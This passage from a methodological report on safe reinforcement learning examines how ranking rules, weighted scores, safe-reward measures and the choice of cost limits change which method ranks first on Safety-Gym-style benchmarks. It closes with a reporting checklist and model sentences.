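Papers use many other rules to rank methods, and the choice of rule can change which method ranks first. The table applies several of them to CUP and SB-TRPO on PointGoal2. The row for cost-free episodes uses results from *Safety-Biased Policy Optimisation* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025), the first version of Wagner and colleagues' paper, in which SB-TRPO had a return of 1.5 and a cost of 16. The other rows use the revised version.

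| Rule | CUP | SB-TRPO | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible first, limit 25 | Infeasible | 2.4 | SB-TRPO |
| Feasible first, limit 120 | 7.2 | 2.4 | CUP |
| Pareto dominance | Not dominated | Not dominated | Neither |
| J_r − 0.04 J_c | 2.8 | 1.7 | CUP |
| J_r − 0.06 J_c | 0.6 | 1.3 | SB-TRPO |
| Average return over cost-free episodes only | 6.5 | 1.5 | CUP |
| Average return, with unsafe episodes counted as 0 | 0.95 | 1.6 | SB-TRPO |

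Feasible-first ranking follows directly from the constrained problem. It places every policy that meets the cost limit above every policy that doesn't, then ranks feasible policies by return and infeasible ones by cost. Setting the limit still requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, but the limit is in units that people can check.

Feasible-first ranking changes abruptly at the cost limit, so measurement error matters most there. On Li and colleagues' Goal task, where the limit was 20, PPO-Lagrangian trained with the true cost function and earned a return of 23.50 at an average cost of 20.70. RLSF earned only 5.78 at a cost of 8.20. Applied to these averages, the rule ranks RLSF above PPO-Lagrangian because PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by 0.70, which is less than one standard error.

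A third category for policies whose status is uncertain would avoid this. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, RLSF's 95 per cent interval for cost is clearly within the limit and PPO-BT's is clearly above it. PPO-Lagrangian's interval runs from about 18 to 23 and PbCRL's from 16 to 21, so both are undecided. More seeds could settle them. Counting undecided policies as feasible would reward researchers for running too few seeds.

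### What Pareto dominance leaves undecided

A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy in the comparison dominates it. This rule needs no cost limit and no weighting of cost against return, but it often leaves many methods unranked. In Kanwar and colleagues' results for PointGoal2, six of the twelve methods are Pareto-efficient, with costs from 7.3 to 110. A motionless policy would dominate two of them, because both have slightly negative returns and positive costs. Benchmarks should therefore include one wherever standing still is safe.

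A Pareto-efficient policy may still exceed the cost budget. Ramanujam and colleagues found that TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven cases but met the budget of 25 in only five. It could have exceeded the budget in the other two and remained Pareto-efficient because no other method had both a higher reward and a lower violation.

The result also depends on which measures are used. Kanwar and colleagues describe SB-TRPO as consistently Pareto-optimal, but P3O dominates it in their own averages for the Swimmer task. P3O no longer dominates if safety is measured by the share of cost-free episodes instead of average cost.

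Some claims depend on a performance threshold that is easy to overlook. Kanwar and colleagues write that, among methods with positive reward, SB-TRPO always has the best cost or the best share of cost-free episodes, apart from two exceptions they discuss. On PointGoal2, the method RCPO had a lower cost than SB-TRPO (12 against 16) and more cost-free episodes (80 per cent against 72). The claim excludes RCPO because its average return was −0.00026, with a standard deviation of 0.41. It is reasonable to exclude a robot that achieves nothing, but a return of +0.00026 would have been just as useless and would have kept RCPO in the comparison, where it did better than SB-TRPO on both measures. The claim would be more robust if it used a return target well above zero, set before training.

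### The judgement inside a single score

The simplest single score is J_r − wJ_c, where w is the amount of return that one unit of cost cancels. CUP and SB-TRPO score equally on PointGoal2 when

7.2 − 110w = 2.4 − 18w, so w = 4.8/92 ≈ 0.052.

CUP scores higher than SB-TRPO below this weight and lower above it. Choosing CUP means judging that one more unit of return is worth at least 19 more units of cost. Above a weight of about 0.13, a robot that stands still scores higher than either method.

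The results don't determine which weight is right. A weight of 0.05 would be indefensibly low for contact with a person, but it might be too high for brushing against a soft marker. The crossover is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.016, judging by the spreads over five seeds and assuming return and cost vary independently. A single score makes sense when somebody can justify the exchange rate, for example because reward and cost are both sums of money.

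Ramanujam and colleagues avoid choosing one weight. They first find the Pareto-efficient algorithms and then score each with

S_α = αR̃ − (1 − α)C̃,

where R̃ and C̃ are reward and violation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They compute the score at 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1, and the algorithm that wins at the most values counts as the best performer. This shows how far a ranking depends on the weight, which a score at one weight can't do. Counting wins, however, treats all weights as equally reasonable, including α = 1, which ignores safety altogether.

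Rescaling involves another judgement, and Ramanujam and colleagues warn that it can shrink large differences in violation and favour high-reward methods. If we rescale the PointGoal2 results from the lowest to the highest value among the methods in the revised SB-TRPO paper, CUP beats SB-TRPO when α is above about 0.65. Adding a method with a cost of 500 and an ordinary return moves all the other costs closer together, and CUP then wins when α is above about 0.27. The share of weights for which CUP wins rises from 35 to 73 per cent, although neither policy has changed.

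A weighted sum can also exclude a method that a cost limit would select. In Kanwar and colleagues' results, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 2.8 at a cost of 42. This is the best return within a cost limit of 50, but it doesn't win at any weight, because a random mixture of SB-TRPO and FOCOPS would have a return of about 3.3 at the same cost. If nobody is willing to deploy such a mixture, excluding PPO-Lagrangian is unfair.

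### Cost removed and reward kept

Some tasks have no stated cost limit. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies agents that see the reward and a set of safe expert demonstrations but neither the costs nor the constraints. Its method, SafeQIL, estimates how safe a state is by how closely it resembles the demonstrated ones. The agent may become too cautious if it avoids everything unfamiliar, or unsafe if it enters unfamiliar states to get high rewards.

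In such a setting, evaluators who can measure cost may compare the agent with an unconstrained baseline, π₀:

cost removed = 1 − J_c(π)/J_c(π₀)

reward kept = J_r(π)/J_r(π₀).

These percentages are easy to understand, but they don't show whether a policy is safe enough. In OmniSafe's results, TD3-Lagrangian's cost on Ant was 93 per cent lower than TD3's but still 63.3. In Ji and colleagues' results on PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was only 53 per cent lower than PPO's, but it met the limit of 25.

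A less safe baseline also makes every method appear to remove more cost. As the HalfCheetah example showed, reward kept penalises safe methods for losing return that may require unsafe behaviour. The two percentages help describe what a method changed, but where a cost limit exists, the best known feasible return is a better denominator.

### Cost-free episodes and safe reward

Average cost doesn't show how violations are spread over episodes, so Kanwar and colleagues report the safety probability, the share of episodes with no cost at all. On PointGoal2 it was 72 per cent for SB-TRPO and 15 per cent for CUP. This measure suits tasks where any violation is a failure. But an episode with one brief contact counts the same as one with 500, so average cost is still needed.

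The paper also reports a "safe reward", which its two versions define differently. In the first version, it is the average return over cost-free episodes only. CUP scores 6.5 and SB-TRPO 1.5, although CUP was safe in fewer than one in six episodes. A method could score highly by taking risks and occasionally avoiding cost by luck, or by staying safe only on easy layouts.

The revised version averages over all N episodes and counts the unsafe ones as zero:

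safe reward = (1/N) Σ R_i · 1[C_i = 0],

where R_i and C_i are the return and cost of episode i, and the last factor is 1 if the episode had no cost and 0 otherwise. CUP's score falls to 0.95, below SB-TRPO's 1.6. This is a clear improvement, because a method now gets credit only for return it earns safely, in proportion to how often it does so.

The revised measure, safe reward, fails when returns are negative, because an unsafe episode then scores better than a safe one. This happened on Swimmer when Kanwar and colleagues raised the cost limit from 0 to 15. C-TRPO's share of cost-free episodes fell from 97 per cent to about 1 per cent, but its safe reward rose from −18 to 0.05 because nearly every episode had become unsafe. Reporting safety probability alongside safe reward, as the paper does, makes this problem visible.

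The first version combined its measures into one score:

SCR = safety probability × safe reward / (cost + 1).

SB-TRPO had the highest SCR on seven of eight tasks. On PointGoal2 it scored 0.064 and CUP scored 0.0085. To match that score with its cost and safety probability unchanged, CUP would have needed an average return of about 47 in its cost-free episodes, seven times what it achieved. This exchange rate between return and safety comes from the SCR formula, and nothing in the task supports it. Dividing by cost + 1 also makes the ranking depend on the units of cost.

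Negative returns distort SCR too. On PointPush2, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO had similar safe rewards of −0.49 and −0.57. PPO-Lagrangian had over four times RCPO's cost and fewer cost-free episodes, but its SCR was better (−0.010 against −0.058) because dividing a negative number by a larger cost brings it closer to zero.

### The dispute over cost limits

Feasible-first ranking needs a limit, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. Kanwar and colleagues argue that using a positive limit confuses the problem's specification with a tuning parameter. They estimate that, to progress, training needs a violation of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on PointPush and well below 1 on the Velocity and Circle tasks. This amount also varies with the algorithm and the network. A researcher who picks the limit at which training works well is therefore setting the acceptable level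 of harm according to the algorithm.

This is a strong argument against tuning the limit to suit a method. But a limit of zero makes sense for catastrophes, not for resources the agent has to use. In Kanwar and colleagues' own example, a drone has to finish its mission before its battery runs out, so the battery's capacity sets a limit above zero.

A zero limit also affects which methods look good. Kanwar and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods then depend heavily on the initial multiplier, because the multiplier can't fall. CPO and C-TRPO spend much of their training in recovery. To show how much this mattered, the revised SB-TRPO paper reports results for four baselines retrained with a limit of 15. The table gives their safe reward on PointGoal2, which counts unsafe episodes as zero, and then their share of cost-free episodes. SB-TRPO, which takes no limit, had a safe reward of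 1.6, and 68 per cent of its episodes were cost-free.

| Method | Limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 / 79% | −0.18 / 82% |
| CPO | −1.3 / 86% | 0.29 / 69% |
| RCPO | −0.01 / 85% | 1.0 / 71% |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 / 88% | 1.2 / 66% |

SB-TRPO's lead over C-TRPO shrinks from 3.8 to 0.4, which could be chance with five seeds. Much of its advantage on this task therefore depends on giving the baselines a limit of zero. Comparing the methods at that limit is still fair for someone who needs zero cost and would otherwise train C-TRPO that way, but it is weak evidence that SB-TRPO is the better algorithm in general.

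Li and colleagues take the opposite approach and set a separate limit for each task: 5 for the Velocity tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They argue, citing an experiment with a uniform limit, that a loose uniform limit has no effect on easy tasks, while a tight one makes hard tasks infeasible. The practical concern is sound, because if a limit pushes every method's return close to zero, the benchmark results can't be used to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

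But "infeasible" may mean only that current algorithms fail. In the study by Liu and colleagues, TD3-SGPC earned a return of 33.8 at a cost of 8.8 on PointButton1, so a useful return on Button doesn't require a limit of 40, at least at level 1. Kanwar and colleagues warn about this problem. Task-specific limits help distinguish between methods that are currently comparable, provided researchers choose the limits from independent runs and revise them as methods improve. They are little guide to how safe a robot should be.

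Testing at several cost limits, as Spoor and colleagues recommend, avoids basing a conclusion on one arbitrary number. This suits research on general-purpose algorithms, where no application sets the limit and the best method may depend on it. However, it requires more training runs, and researchers may be tempted to publish only the results at favourable limits. Including the customary limit of 25 makes the results easier to compare with older work.

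For a real application, the cost limit should be based on how much harm people are prepared to accept. If no method meets the limit, no available method is safe enough, and relaxing the limit until one passes would hide that.

### Designing tasks that can tell methods apart

A benchmark task can fail to test safe learning in two ways. The cost limit may be so loose that an agent trained only for reward already meets it. On PointGoal1, for example, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 48.2, so a limit of 50 would hardly test anything. Or the limit may be so tight that a good method can't earn much more return than a cautious one.

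Tomilin and colleagues say that the tasks in their CRAX benchmark leave room for a higher return within the cost budget. If so, a low return on these tasks indicates a weakness in the method. The most direct evidence for this room is a policy that meets the budget and gets a higher return than the methods tested. Without such a policy, low returns from current methods could also mean that the task doesn't allow a higher return within the budget.

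The solver's optimum in SafeOR-Gym serves this purpose for planning problems. In robot tasks, designers could leave one safe path through the hazards and publish the return and cost of a controller that follows it. Tasks with an unavoidable conflict, such as the Velocity tasks, are still useful, mainly for testing whether a method can stay within a cost limit and use its budget well. Averaging scores over both kinds of task would hide which skill a method lacks.

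### What to report

Results from training are not enough. Ramanujam and colleagues compared the last training epoch with separate test episodes and found large gaps in cost for P3O and FOCOPS in several cases. A comparison of safe methods should include:

- the version of each task, the definition of cost, and what the policy observes;
- the return target and cost limit, chosen before training, with the reason for each;
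- return and cost for every seed, from fresh test episodes, with training cost listed separately;
- the share of cost-free episodes, if a single violation matters;
- results for an unconstrained policy, a motionless one and the best known feasible one, in the same set-up;
- the training budget and tuning effort for each method;
- results at every limit tested;
- for any single score, the weights, the rescaling and the point at which the winner changes.

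The wording of the conclusion should match the evidence. The fourth example below is hypothetical, and the others use results given earlier.

| Evidence | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| One unsafe baseline earns more | "CUP earned 7.2 on PointGoal2 at a cost of 110, and we do not know whether any policy can earn as much at a cost of 25." |
| A sweep with one algorithm | "PPO's return on PointGoal1 fell from 22.8 to 6.6 when we tightened the limit from 25 to 10, but another algorithm may do better." |
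| A better feasible policy | "SEMDP earned 5.29 on PointPush1 with no measured cost, so the task does not force TRPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.68." |
| Varied methods fail, after passing a test with a planted path | "A planner and four learning methods all missed the target within the limit, although each found the planted path in at least nine runs out of ten, so the task probably rules the target out." |
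| An exact solution or a valid certificate | "No policy in the two-route fork can earn more than 5.2 at a cost limit of 1." |
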